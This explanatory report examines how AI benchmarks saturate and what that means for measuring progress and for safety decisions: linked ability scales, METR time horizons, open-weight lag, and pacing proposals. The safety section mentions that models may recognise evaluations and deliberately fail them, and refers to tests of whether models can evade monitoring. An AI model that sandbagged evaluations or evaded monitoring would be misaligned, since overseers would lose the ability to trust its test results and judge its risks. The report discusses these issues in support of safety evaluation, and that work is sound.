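The formula also ignores that equally difficult items can differ in discrimination, or how sharply they separate strong models from weak ones. *DualEval* (2026) found that the most informative 10% of items reproduced the full ranking of models almost exactly, with a rank correlation of at least 0.95. Choosing items only by matching their difficulty to the models' ability worked less well, and much of the signal came from discrimination. Writing harder items is therefore not enough if strong and weak models fail them for unrelated reasons.

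Some recent benchmarks still have plenty of difficult items. *GIM* (2026) has 820 tasks that combine several kinds of thinking, and many of them were harder than the estimated ability of the best model tested. If the easier items also distinguish between weaker models, a test like this can avoid both a floor and a ceiling for a while.

Esposito and Zhang assume that the cost of an item rises ever more steeply with its difficulty. Their evidence is pay data from micro1, a company that recruits professionals to train and evaluate AI. The data cover over 1,000 people in law, medicine, engineering and finance, who earned an average of 15–25% more per hour than in their main jobs. This premium was 28 percentage points higher for the hardest quarter of tasks than for the easiest, after adjusting for field, credentials and experience.

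This is reasonable evidence that difficult evaluation work pays better, but it doesn't establish the steep cost curve. The data cover AI training and evaluation tasks in general, so they don't show what it costs to write a benchmark item that frontier models fail. The premium is also fairly small. If an hour of expert work costs 50% more, so does an item that takes the same time. Costs would rise much faster only if each usable item also took more hours. That is plausible for problems like those in FrontierMath, but the pay data don't measure hours per item.

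There is also a conflict of interest, because micro1 supplies the kind of experts that the paper describes as scarce. The company's website lists Esposito and Zhang's paper among its research and names Esposito as its chief economist. This doesn't make the argument wrong, but data from buyers of expert work or from competing suppliers would be more convincing.

Some hard items don't require rare experts. ARC Prize calibrated its games with about 500 members of the public, without selecting for skill at puzzles. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) describes an even cheaper test, in which models had to match the parts of an IKEA product to the steps in its instructions. The top models scored around 40%, while people seemed able to do it in under half an hour. The Erdős benchmark took its questions from an existing collection, and 50 of the 68 conjectures already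 had Lean statements.

Epoch AI agrees that one familiar type of benchmark is exhausted, the type made up of text-only tasks that are easy to mark and take human experts a few hours. It suggests adding images, making the tasks longer, accepting answers that are harder to mark, or setting problems that experts can't solve, though it says all of these take more time and money. Members of its benchmarking team are more optimistic in *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, where they discuss how AI could help build new tests faster.

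Much of the expense may shift from writing test items to running and marking them. Astra's single pass through the Erdős benchmark cost about $20,000, and the wider set of attempts cost more than $220,000. Those proofs are cheap to check with Lean, but First Proof needed thirty experts over two days to judge five systems on ten problems, and would need experts again for every new model.

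## Scales without a fixed top score

A percentage can't rise above 100, so even a very hard benchmark eventually can't show further improvement. Researchers can instead express ability in units that have no maximum and check whether the leading models keep improving after passing the older tests. Such a scale still needs tasks that the best models sometimes fail, because otherwise the results can't show how far the models' ability exceeds the difficulty of the tasks.

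### Linking benchmarks to each other

Suppose a teacher gives two classes different arithmetic tests that have five items in common. The shared items show how the classes compare, so the teacher can work out how much harder one test is than the other. The teacher can then compare the scores of pupils who took different tests. AI benchmarks rarely share items, but many models have been tested on several benchmarks, and a model tested on two benchmarks can link them.

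For example, model A scores 60% on an easy benchmark. Model B scores 90% on the easy benchmark and 20% on a hard one. Model C takes only the hard one and scores 50%. On the simple item curve, a model with score s has an ability that exceeds the items' difficulty by ln(s / (1 − s)). If the easy benchmark has difficulty 0, A's ability is 0.4 and B's is 2.2. B scored 20% on the hard benchmark, so that benchmark's difficulty is 1.4 units above B's ability, at 3.6. C scored 50% on it, so C's ability is also 3.6. C is therefore 3.2 units ahead of A, although they have no benchmark in common.

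Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, linked 38 benchmarks this way, using 1,324 scores from 179 models. Their formula is

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(C − D))),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is a slope that reflects how widely the difficulty of the benchmark's items varies. A computer searches for the values that best reproduce all the scores at once. Only about a fifth of the possible pairs of model and benchmark had a score, so the researchers left out models with results on three benchmarks or fewer, which do little to connect the tests. The scale has no natural zero or unit. They gave WinoGrande, an older test of commonsense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, and measured everything else from there.

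The calculation doesn't use release dates, yet the estimated capability of the best models rose fairly steadily over time, by 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67). GPT-4, from March 2023, is at 1.60, GPT-4o at 1.77 and GPT-5 at 2.65. The rate nearly doubled around April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year, but this is weak evidence of an acceleration because the method falsely detected one in 38% of simulations where progress never sped up.

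A link through a saturated benchmark is fragile. If B had scored 98% on the easy benchmark, one more percentage point would have raised its estimated ability by 0.7 units, and the estimated difficulty of the hard benchmark and ability of model C would have risen with it. Ho and colleagues' method reduces this problem, because near-perfect scores have little influence on the fit when a model also has middling ones. But if a model scored close to 100% on every benchmark, the scores would put no upper limit on its ability, and the estimate would depend mainly on a small penalty against extreme values that the researchers added to the calculation.

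Wrong answer keys add to the problem. If they limit a faultless model to 93.5% on MMLU, the formula counts the missing 6.5% as a lack of capability. The newest benchmarks have a floor problem instead. Few models do well on them, and Ho and colleagues think they have probably overestimated how hard these benchmarks are.

The scale also reduces each model to a single number. This works fairly well for benchmarks with more than 40 scores, where the formula explained about 81% of the variation. But Claude models did better than predicted on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, a test that uses images. If only Claude models had been tested on both a programming benchmark and the others, the programming benchmark would have looked easier than it is. Hofmann and colleagues found that a separate scale for each of their six benchmarks worked better than a single scale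 for all six.

### Choosing items to suit each model

In adaptive testing, the software updates its estimate of the model's ability after each answer, then picks the item that provides the most information at that ability. It stops after a set number of items. Hofmann and colleagues used this method to detect continued improvement in OLMo2-7B after its percentage score had levelled off.

Suppose every item has a discrimination of 1, and the software initially assumes that abilities follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. After a correct answer to an item of difficulty 0, the best estimate of the model's ability is 0.40, so the next item should have a difficulty of about 0.40. A correct answer to that item raises the estimate to 0.74, and a wrong answer lowers it to 0.07.

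The next table shows how well the results on one benchmark predicted a model's rank on another benchmark of the same ability. Each figure is the average distance between the two ranks, so lower is better.

| | 10 items | 50 items | 100 items | 500 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random items, percentage correct | 20.0 | 15.2 | 16.9 | 9.1 |
| Random items, ability estimate | 14.1 | 11.1 | 10.6 | 8.4 |
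| Selected items, ability estimate | 10.1 | 8.8 | 8.7 | 8.3 |

Replacing the percentage with an ability estimate helped at every test length, while selecting the items helped mostly on short tests. Selection also made scores fluctuate less from one point in training to the next, by about half with 500 items compared with the same number of random items. The ability estimate alone did not reduce this fluctuation.

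The selected sets also had fewer known label errors, with an average of 0.01 mislabeled items compared with 0.75 in a random set of 100 MMLU items. Items with wrong answer keys tend to have low discrimination, so the software rarely picks them.

At the top of the range, however, the software can only choose from the items it has. If a model gets even the hardest items right 98% of the time, each item gives about 0.02 units of information instead of the 0.25 from a well-matched item, and the test needs about 13 times as many items for the same precision. If the model gets everything right, the estimate depends on the software's starting assumption about abilities. The evidence for the method also comes from fairly small models during training, the largest with 65 billion parameters, so it is a weak guide to how well the method would separate today's frontier models.

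### Measuring difficulty in human time

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced a scale based on this measure, called the time horizon. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes successfully 50% of the time.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. Each model then attempts every task six times, and software checks the results. Finally, METR fits a curve for each model that relates its chance of success to the length of the task. The curve can be written as

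P = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(log₂ h − log₂ t))),

where t is the task's length, h is the model's horizon and b is the steepness of the curve. This is the item curve from item response theory, with the logarithm of the horizon as the ability and the logarithm of the task's length as the difficulty. If a model has an 8-hour horizon and b is 0.7, its expected success rate is 89% on one-hour tasks, 80% on two-hour tasks, 50% on eight-hour tasks and 33% on sixteen-hour tasks.

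A horizon of 8 hours refers to how long tasks take people, and models usually finish them several times faster. Success also varies between tasks of similar length, so a model with an 8-hour horizon doesn't have an even chance on every 8-hour task. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

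The time a task takes humans is also an imperfect guide to how hard it is for models. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 models on METR's 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of human time. They found that difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, but rose close to evenly outside that range. A model therefore needed much less improvement to go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. When they plotted their estimates of ability without converting them to human time, the trend looked almost the same as METR's, so the long-run rise is not just a product of measuring ability in hours.

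Errors in the human times matter more for individual horizons than for the trend. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable timings and relied on an expert's estimate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that systematic errors in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but that every variation of the analysis changed the doubling time by less than 10%. If all the human times were too long by the same factor, the horizons would be too long by that factor as well, but the growth rate would stay the same. A bias that increased with task length would be more serious. For example, if METR recruited better people for harder tasks, the longest tasks would look too short, and growth in horizons would look too slow. ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to test for this.

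### When models passed the longest tasks

The time horizon has no maximum, but METR's estimates became much less certain as models approached the length of the longest task in its set. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists a horizon of about 4.9 hours for Claude Opus 4.5, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.7 to 10.4 hours. Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) reports a horizon of about 12 hours for its successor, Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

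The second interval is wider and lopsided. The estimate is 2.3 times the lower end, and the upper end is 5.5 times the estimate. The model had passed too many tasks for its horizon to be much shorter than 12 hours, but there were too few very long tasks to rule out a much longer one. Cotra, who works at METR, adds that the human times for the long tasks were more often guesses. In May 2026 METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

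This was a ceiling effect, but it appeared as a wide confidence interval instead of a plateau. That made METR's chart less misleading than a leaderboard with the same problem, where a score near 100% can look very precise while giving little information about the model's ability.

METR then added harder tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that horizons grew from about an hour in March 2025 to as much as 27 hours in November 2026, and that they were doubling about every 3.6 months. Those two horizons alone, 20 months apart, give a doubling time of 4.2 months, slightly longer than the reported one.

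The new tasks have moved the limit but not removed it. Nguyen and Fithian think it would be difficult to extend the method beyond tasks of about 30 hours, the longest in the set they studied. They also point out that difficulty may not rise evenly with human time among longer tasks. If it rose steeply at some length, horizons would seem to stall there even if models kept improving at the same rate, and if it stayed flat over a range of lengths, horizons would seem to jump suddenly.

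### Whether the top has stalled

Results on these scales contradict the claim that the best models have stopped improving, at least on tasks with checkable answers. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the longest time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, and METR measured 27 hours a month before the year ended. The comparison is rough because the two numbers refer to different sets of tasks, but if the best models had stopped improving, the longest horizon would have stayed near its January level of 5 hours.

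The Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which combines many tests and is meant for comparisons over time, shows the same thing. No publicly available closed model reached 337 on it until September 2026, according to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). By 3 December, Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 368, while the top scores on GPQA Diamond were almost level.

The evidence is weaker for work that depends on judgment. METR's update included more open-ended tasks, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Neither result shows that progress has stalled, because each covers only one date and models could improve without yet producing a useful evaluation. Kinniment and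 colleagues find that models are improving on tasks that are hard to score.

Horizons on real work also seem to be far shorter. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared internal data from OpenAI and Google with METR-style horizons estimated from the models' scores on a linked scale. At an 80% success rate, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as those OpenAI observed on its own research tasks, and 41 times as long as Google's. This is a good reason not to read a 27-hour horizon as the ability to do any 27-hour job. METR gives a similar warning, because its tasks are self-contained and clearly specified while most real work is not. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew between June and October, but much more slowly than extrapolations predicted.

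The amount of computing allowed per task can matter as much as the model. In a study of 291 cybersecurity tasks described by The Decoder, GPT-5.3 Codex had a horizon of 3.1 hours with a limit of two million tokens (the chunks of text that models read and write) and 10.5 hours with a limit of ten million. Horizons in that study had been doubling every 5.7 months since 2024, so the higher limit raised the horizon about as much as ten months of progress would. An evaluator who kept an old limit for new models could record a plateau that would disappear with a higher limit.

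### Four companies within 25 points

If the top is still rising, the leading developers may nevertheless be converging. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index puts four companies within 25 points of each other on a rating scale based on human votes. People see two models' answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. The ratings have no maximum, and the gap between two models predicts how often the higher-rated one should win:

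win rate = 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap/400)).

A gap of 25 points gives a win rate of about 54%. About 750 votes would be enough to distinguish that from a coin flip at 95% confidence, and 1,500 would do so about 80% of the time, so a shortage of votes is not the main problem.

It is less clear that voters can still judge which answer is better. If most people ask questions that all the leading models answer well, they will choose between the answers by style or at random. Suppose the better model wins 90% of the votes on one prompt in ten and 50% on the rest. Its overall win rate is 54%, which corresponds to the 25-point gap. On the hard tenth alone, the gap would be about 380 points. The same problem arises with hard prompts if voters can't recognise a mistake in an expert-level proof or a long program.

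The small gap is therefore good evidence that ordinary users see little difference between the four companies' models, but much weaker evidence that the models are equally capable. Leaderboard operators could check this by calculating separate ratings for prompts with verifiable answers, or for voters with expertise in the subject. If the gap is wider in those ratings, the ceiling came partly from ordinary voters' limited ability to tell better answers from worse ones.

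The linked scale, which doesn't depend on voters, also placed the leaders close together. Ho and colleagues found that the top ten models of late 2025, which included models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, were within about 0.2 units of each other. At 0.55 units a year, that gap is a little over four months of progress. The top ten can include several models from one company, so this isn't quite a comparison of companies, but it supports the view that the leading developers were months rather than years apart.

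### How far behind the followers are

A gap in time is easier to interpret than a gap in points. Raschka takes the score of an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, and counts the days since a publicly available closed model first scored at least as high. This lag depends only on the order of the scores, so stretching part of the scale would not change it. The method therefore avoids the scaling problem that Bond and Lang found in reading tests.

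Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model on 3 December 2026, was 93 days behind. Its lag was 64 days when its weights came out on 4 November and grew by a day each day after that, so estimates of the lag depend partly on how recently a good open-weight model came out. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. Earlier releases don't show a clear trend. At launch, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind, DeepSeek-R1 130 and Kimi K3 95.

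Other researchers have estimated the lag on different scales. Epoch AI published estimates in October 2025 and May 2026 using its Epoch Capabilities Index, an updated version of the linked scale from Ho and colleagues. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) fitted a lag to METR's horizons. For cybersecurity, Epoch AI built a separate linked scale from about fifteen benchmarks. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used that scale for the estimate in the last row.

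| Scale | Date of estimate | Lag of the best open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | October 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | May 2026 | 4 months |
| METR time horizons | September 2026 | 4.4 months |
| Artificial Analysis Progress Index | December 2026 | 3 months |
| Linked cybersecurity benchmarks | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

The general estimates range from 3 to 4.4 months and show no sign of narrowing over 14 months. The trend in cybersecurity is less clear. In July 2026, AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, published its first analysis of the cybersecurity lag, which put it at four to seven months, down from six to ten, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. Barry's later estimate is at the upper end of that range, so it doesn't continue the decline, although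 the two analyses used different tests.

A forecast from June 2026 shows the risk of relying on one index. Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, drew a line through the shrinking lag on Artificial Analysis's main index, which reached zero on 3 December 2026. Dborin doubted this because the average lag across 18 benchmarks had stayed at just under five months. Raschka's figure of 93 days is for the same date, on a related index.

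Lags also have weaknesses. *How far behind are open models?* points out that the first model to cross a threshold has often had a lucky result. Evaluators usually test more closed models than open ones, so closed models get more chances to cross early, which makes the lag look longer. On a saturated benchmark, where every strong model might score between 94% and 96%, a lucky run can instead put an open-weight model level with the newest closed one and reduce its measured lag to almost nothing.

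A lag measures how long ago closed models were at open models' present level. After a sudden advance, this can differ a lot from the time open models will need to reach today's frontier. On Epoch AI's cybersecurity scale, Anthropic's Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, so open-weight models might take longer than usual to match it. Raschka notes that companies may also have reached a given score with private models before releasing one to the public. In that case, the lag behind the best existing models is longer.

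If the follower stays a constant number of months behind the leader, the gap between their horizons in hours grows. When horizons double every d months, a lag of L months makes the leader's horizon 2^(L/d) times as long as the follower's. With METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, a three-month lag makes it 1.8 times as long. Mozilla gets a similar ratio, 1.74, from a longer lag and a longer doubling time of 5.5 months for closed models. In Mozilla's fit, the horizons of open-weight models double every 3.9 months, which would close the gap in about 11 months if both rates continued, but the lags in the table give little reason to expect that.

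On a fixed test, a follower can appear to be catching up with a leader even when its lag in time is constant. In the next table, the follower is always three months behind, and both horizons double every 3.6 months. The table uses the curve for time horizons with b set to 0.7, and its last three columns show how the two would score on a benchmark of one-hour tasks.

| Leader's horizon | Follower's horizon | Leader's score | Follower's score | Gap in points |
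|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 34 minutes | 50.0% | 35.8% | 14.2 |
| 3 hours | 1.7 hours | 75.2% | 62.9% | 12.3 |
| 9 hours | 5.1 hours | 90.2% | 83.7% | 6.5 |
| 27 hours | 15 hours | 96.5% | 94.0% | 2.6 |

Between the first row and the last, both horizons grew 27-fold, and the difference between them widened from 26 minutes to about 12 hours. The follower still gained more points than the leader, 58 against 47, which makes progress look concentrated at the low end.

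## Capability tests used in safety decisions

AI companies also use capability tests to decide which safeguards a new model needs. For example, a company may promise not to release a model that could help novices make biological weapons unless strong protections are in place. Sixteen companies signed safety commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024. Open Philanthropy, which funds AI safety research, has warned that such if-then commitments depend on accurate tests, and that capability tests are not on track to play the role people expect.

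In safety decisions, a company usually wants to show that its model can't do something. According to *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI justify releasing their models partly by citing upper limits on risk. A saturated test can't provide an upper limit.

### How a low score rules out a danger

Testers can't ask a model to build a real weapon, so they use a stand-in, such as questions about laboratory work. The stand-in should be easier than the real task, so that a model that can't answer the questions very probably can't guide someone through the whole process. A model that answers them correctly might still fail at the real task.

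Suppose testers initially estimate a 20% chance that a new model has a dangerous ability, and a model with the ability would pass the test 95% of the time. How much the result should change their estimate depends on how often models without the ability also pass.

| Pass rate of models without the ability | Estimate after a fail | Estimate after a pass |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.4% | 70% |
| 50% | 2.4% | 32% |
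| 90% | 11% | 21% |

In the first row, a failure nearly rules out the danger. In the last row, the test has saturated, so a pass raises the estimate only from 20% to 21%. A model at the ceiling can do the stand-in task, but its score doesn't show how far it exceeds that level or whether it could do the real task.

A low score is reassuring only if the model performed as well as it could. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists as a limitation that models may recognise evaluations more often than the company believes. If three in ten models with the dangerous ability would fail on purpose, a failure in the first row would leave an 8.5% chance of danger instead of 1.4%. A weak harness (the software around the model) can also hide much of a model's ability, as GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 showed, and this could make a dangerous model look safe.

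A harder test raises the ceiling, but failing it may not rule out that a model can do an easier, dangerous task. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* suggests testing models on previously unsolved problems, such as the open problems in FrontierMath. These are useful for measuring progress, but a model that can't prove an open conjecture may still be able to guide a novice through known, dangerous chemistry.

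### Saturated tests at Anthropic

Anthropic's 2026 safety reports include several cases where tests reached their limit. In February the company argued that Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily automate the jobs of Anthropic's entry-level researchers, and that the risk of this model or weaker ones automating research and development was therefore very low. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* points out that most of the company's tests of autonomy had saturated, so the conclusion rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff.

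People who use a model every day may notice weaknesses that no benchmark covers, but 16 people is a small sample. Even if Anthropic had picked them at random and all 16 had said that the model couldn't do the job, up to 17% of their colleagues could have disagreed. The 16 may also share blind spots, and they work for the company whose decision depends on their answers. A majority vote is also a poor way to use such a survey, because it would be a serious warning if even four of the 16 thought the model could replace a junior researcher.

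In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought Anthropic was right to release the model under the safeguards it chose, but he argued that the process was breaking down and was not on track to give reliable answers for Claude Opus 5.

By August, Anthropic still didn't believe AI had doubled the speed of its research, but it was less confident in that judgment because its most concrete task-based tests had begun to saturate, according to the investment platform Webull. Anthropic's August report also changed its thresholds for automated research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. New thresholds may be better, but they make verdicts harder to compare with earlier ones.

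In cybersecurity, Claude Mythos Preview passed all the tasks in Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, according to *Overview*, a summary of its system card (a developer's report on a model's abilities and safety tests). It scored 0.83 out of 1 on a second benchmark, CyberGym. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, refers to other tests, including one based on the Firefox browser. Mythos 5.1 did much better than Claude Opus 5 on almost all of them, so these tests could still distinguish between strong models.

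Anthropic also changed its safety policy in February 2026 to put less weight on whether a model is above or below a threshold and more on an overall assessment of risk, according to *Section 2* of the same summary. This avoids treating a saturated test as decisive, but it relies more on the judgment of whoever weighs the evidence and makes it harder for outsiders to say what result would have changed the conclusion.

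### What the substitutes can show

Anthropic judges a model's biology risk partly by what the model does badly. Its lower threshold, CB-1, covers models that could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. CB-2 covers models that could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 places that model above CB-1 but below CB-2, partly because it had not improved on several weaknesses that the company considered disqualifying for CB-2 when it assessed Mythos 5.1.

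The argument that a model can't complete a dangerous task because it lacks a required skill can work even when its average score is near the ceiling, since one missing skill may be enough to make the whole task fail. The argument is less convincing if better software or a person working with the model could supply that skill.

A company can also argue that a new model is no more dangerous than one it has already assessed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 bases its overall conclusion on the finding that the model doesn't advance the frontier beyond the company's most capable model. The argument is reasonable if the earlier assessment was sound and the tests can rank the two models. On a saturated test, however, a stronger model may score no higher than a weaker one. Over ten releases, gains too small to detect individually could add up to a large improvement, so it would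 be safer to compare each new model with a fixed older one as well.

Trials with people come closer to measuring the real danger. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, describes a simulation in which novices attempt the main steps of a biological attack, some with access to a model and some without. The difference between the groups' success rates measures how much the model helps, and it reflects the mistakes people make when they follow the model's advice, which a written exam can't capture.

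Such trials need many participants to detect or rule out a benefit from the model. If 20% of novices succeed without the model and 40% with it, researchers need about 80 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With only 20 in each group and equal success rates of 20%, the 95% confidence interval would still include an increase of 25 percentage points. A trial can also saturate if nearly everyone with access to an older model completes the simulation, because it then can't show that a newer model helps more.

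Longer tasks leave more room for improvement but usually test a narrower range of skills. In *Summary of METR's predeployment evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2*, METR (2026) judged the model substantially better than Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. METR based this mainly on the model's performance on one task, the Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, along with Anthropic's answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an Anthropic researcher. METR thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research, but was uncertain. Performance on one demanding task can reveal an advance that many easy tasks miss, but it can't show how far that advance extends to other kinds of research.

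For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR saw a lot of the company's internal evidence, much of which had several plausible interpretations. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Internal evidence may be much better than a saturated benchmark, but nobody outside can repeat the analysis. *EvalSafetyGap* similarly treats system cards as authoritative about the procedure a developer reports, but not as independent evidence of how safe the model is compared with others.

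Another substitute is to measure AI's effect on research directly. The Opus 5.5 card reports that Anthropic's internal measures don't show that AI has caused a sustained doubling in the pace of development. Speed has no maximum, so this measure can't saturate as a percentage does. But it can understate large gains in ability. If AI made half of the work ten times as fast and left the other half unchanged, research overall would be only 1.8 times as fast. Researchers also have to estimate how fast they would have worked without AI, which they can't observe.

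### A waiting period for stronger models

The debate over slowing AI development has made these measurement problems more urgent. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators who work inside AI companies. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, opposes a general pause but wants a speed limit to stop AI systems from building their own successors without human involvement.

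The speed limit would be a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days during which a company could not use a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" to improve future frontier models (essay quoted in Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment, for each model that "advances the frontier of capabilities". Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls this wholly inadequate.

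Both versions require someone to decide when a model is strong enough to trigger the wait. A saturated benchmark would be a poor trigger because, if the rule required a gain of five points, no model could meet it once the previous one had scored above 95%.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed a measure that doesn't depend on test questions. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that developers should compare how well their models predict text. During pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token in a text. Its loss on N tokens of unseen text is

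loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln(p),

where p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. Perplexity is exp(loss). A model that gave every correct token a probability of one in four would have a loss of 1.39 and a perplexity of 4. Under Pachocki's proposal, developers would agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not cross them until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough.

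Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that loss has remained useful while many benchmarks have become obsolete, and that improvements in loss have accompanied advances in reasoning, mathematics and cybersecurity. But some text is unpredictable, so loss must have a minimum, and nobody knows what it is. Near that minimum, loss would also have little room left to fall. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) report in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that Pachocki acknowledges this difficulty and three others: loss figures are hard to compare between companies, don't correspond to particular dangers, and miss improvements made after pretraining.

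The main objection in Anthropic's reply is that loss doesn't capture those later improvements. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), the company's chief science officer, welcomes the proposal and publishes Anthropic's loss curve, but points out that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports the figures Kaplan used for OpenAI's models. The capability scores come from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's linked scale.

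| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, although o3 scored 12 points higher. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to give a lower bound on a model's capabilities but not an upper bound. A saturated test also gives only a lower bound. Loss can still measure progress in pretraining after benchmarks no longer do, but it can't show that a model's capabilities are below a dangerous level.

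Companies could also manipulate a model's loss. Larsen and colleagues point out that a developer could surely build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z. The model would give almost no probability to words containing that letter, so its loss on ordinary text would make it look less capable than it is. Giving a probability of one in a million to just 1% of the tokens would typically raise the loss by more than 0.1.

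Kaplan is still concerned that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which may carry a greater risk of models acting against human intentions. *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网, explains that Anthropic has thousands of environments for this training and evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

Kaplan would therefore keep loss as one measure and add three others: a capability index for fully trained models, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and an estimate of how much AI is accelerating AI research. Outside auditors working within the companies would check the results. This partly answers a complaint Leicht (2026) had made two weeks earlier in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, that nobody knew how pacing would work.

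Of these, the capability index comes closest to a trigger for the waiting period, because it includes the effects of reinforcement learning and can combine tests of different difficulty. It still needs some tests that the newest models fail. The size of a gain is less certain than the order of the scores. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* compares the index to IQ, where the step from 115 to 130 need not be the same increase in ability as the step from 85 to 100. The waiting period could avoid this problem by applying to any model that scores higher than its predecessors, rather than requiring a gain of ten points.

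The acceleration estimate comes too late to trigger the waiting period. A company can measure how much a model speeds up its research only after its researchers have started using the model, and the waiting period is meant to delay that use. The estimate could still help regulators decide whether the next wait should be longer.

Even a perfect trigger might not delay AI progress by much. Lifland estimates that waits of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and that Anthropic's 14-day wait would delay it by about two weeks. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months. The delays are short because researchers would keep using the best model already in use, which is only slightly weaker. Both estimates come from the AI Futures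 Project's modelling, so they aren't independent, and they depend on uncertain assumptions about how fast AI could improve itself.

Lifland prefers to cap the computing power that companies use for AI research. Such a cap would not require capability tests, and computing power is easier to measure than ability. But computing power is an imperfect guide to progress. Faisal reports that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took under 10²⁶ operations to train, far fewer than outsiders had assumed.

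### When a saturated test is enough

A saturated test can still justify precautions. The need for a safeguard depends on whether a model is above a threshold, not how far above it is, so full marks are enough if the test covers the dangerous ability itself. Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview because of its cybersecurity abilities, although its safety policy didn't require this. It didn't need to know how much harder a test the model could have passed.

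Precaution can make sense even if the test is only a stand-in. Suppose that leaving out a necessary safeguard would be 50 times as bad as adding an unnecessary one. A company should add the safeguard whenever the chance of danger is above 2%. In the first row of the table of estimates, the chance falls to 1.4% if the model fails the test, so the company can do without the safeguard. In the last row, the chance is at least 11% whether the model passes or fails, so the company should add the safeguard either way. The saturated test no longer affects the decision, and the company should be cautious because nothing has ruled the danger out.

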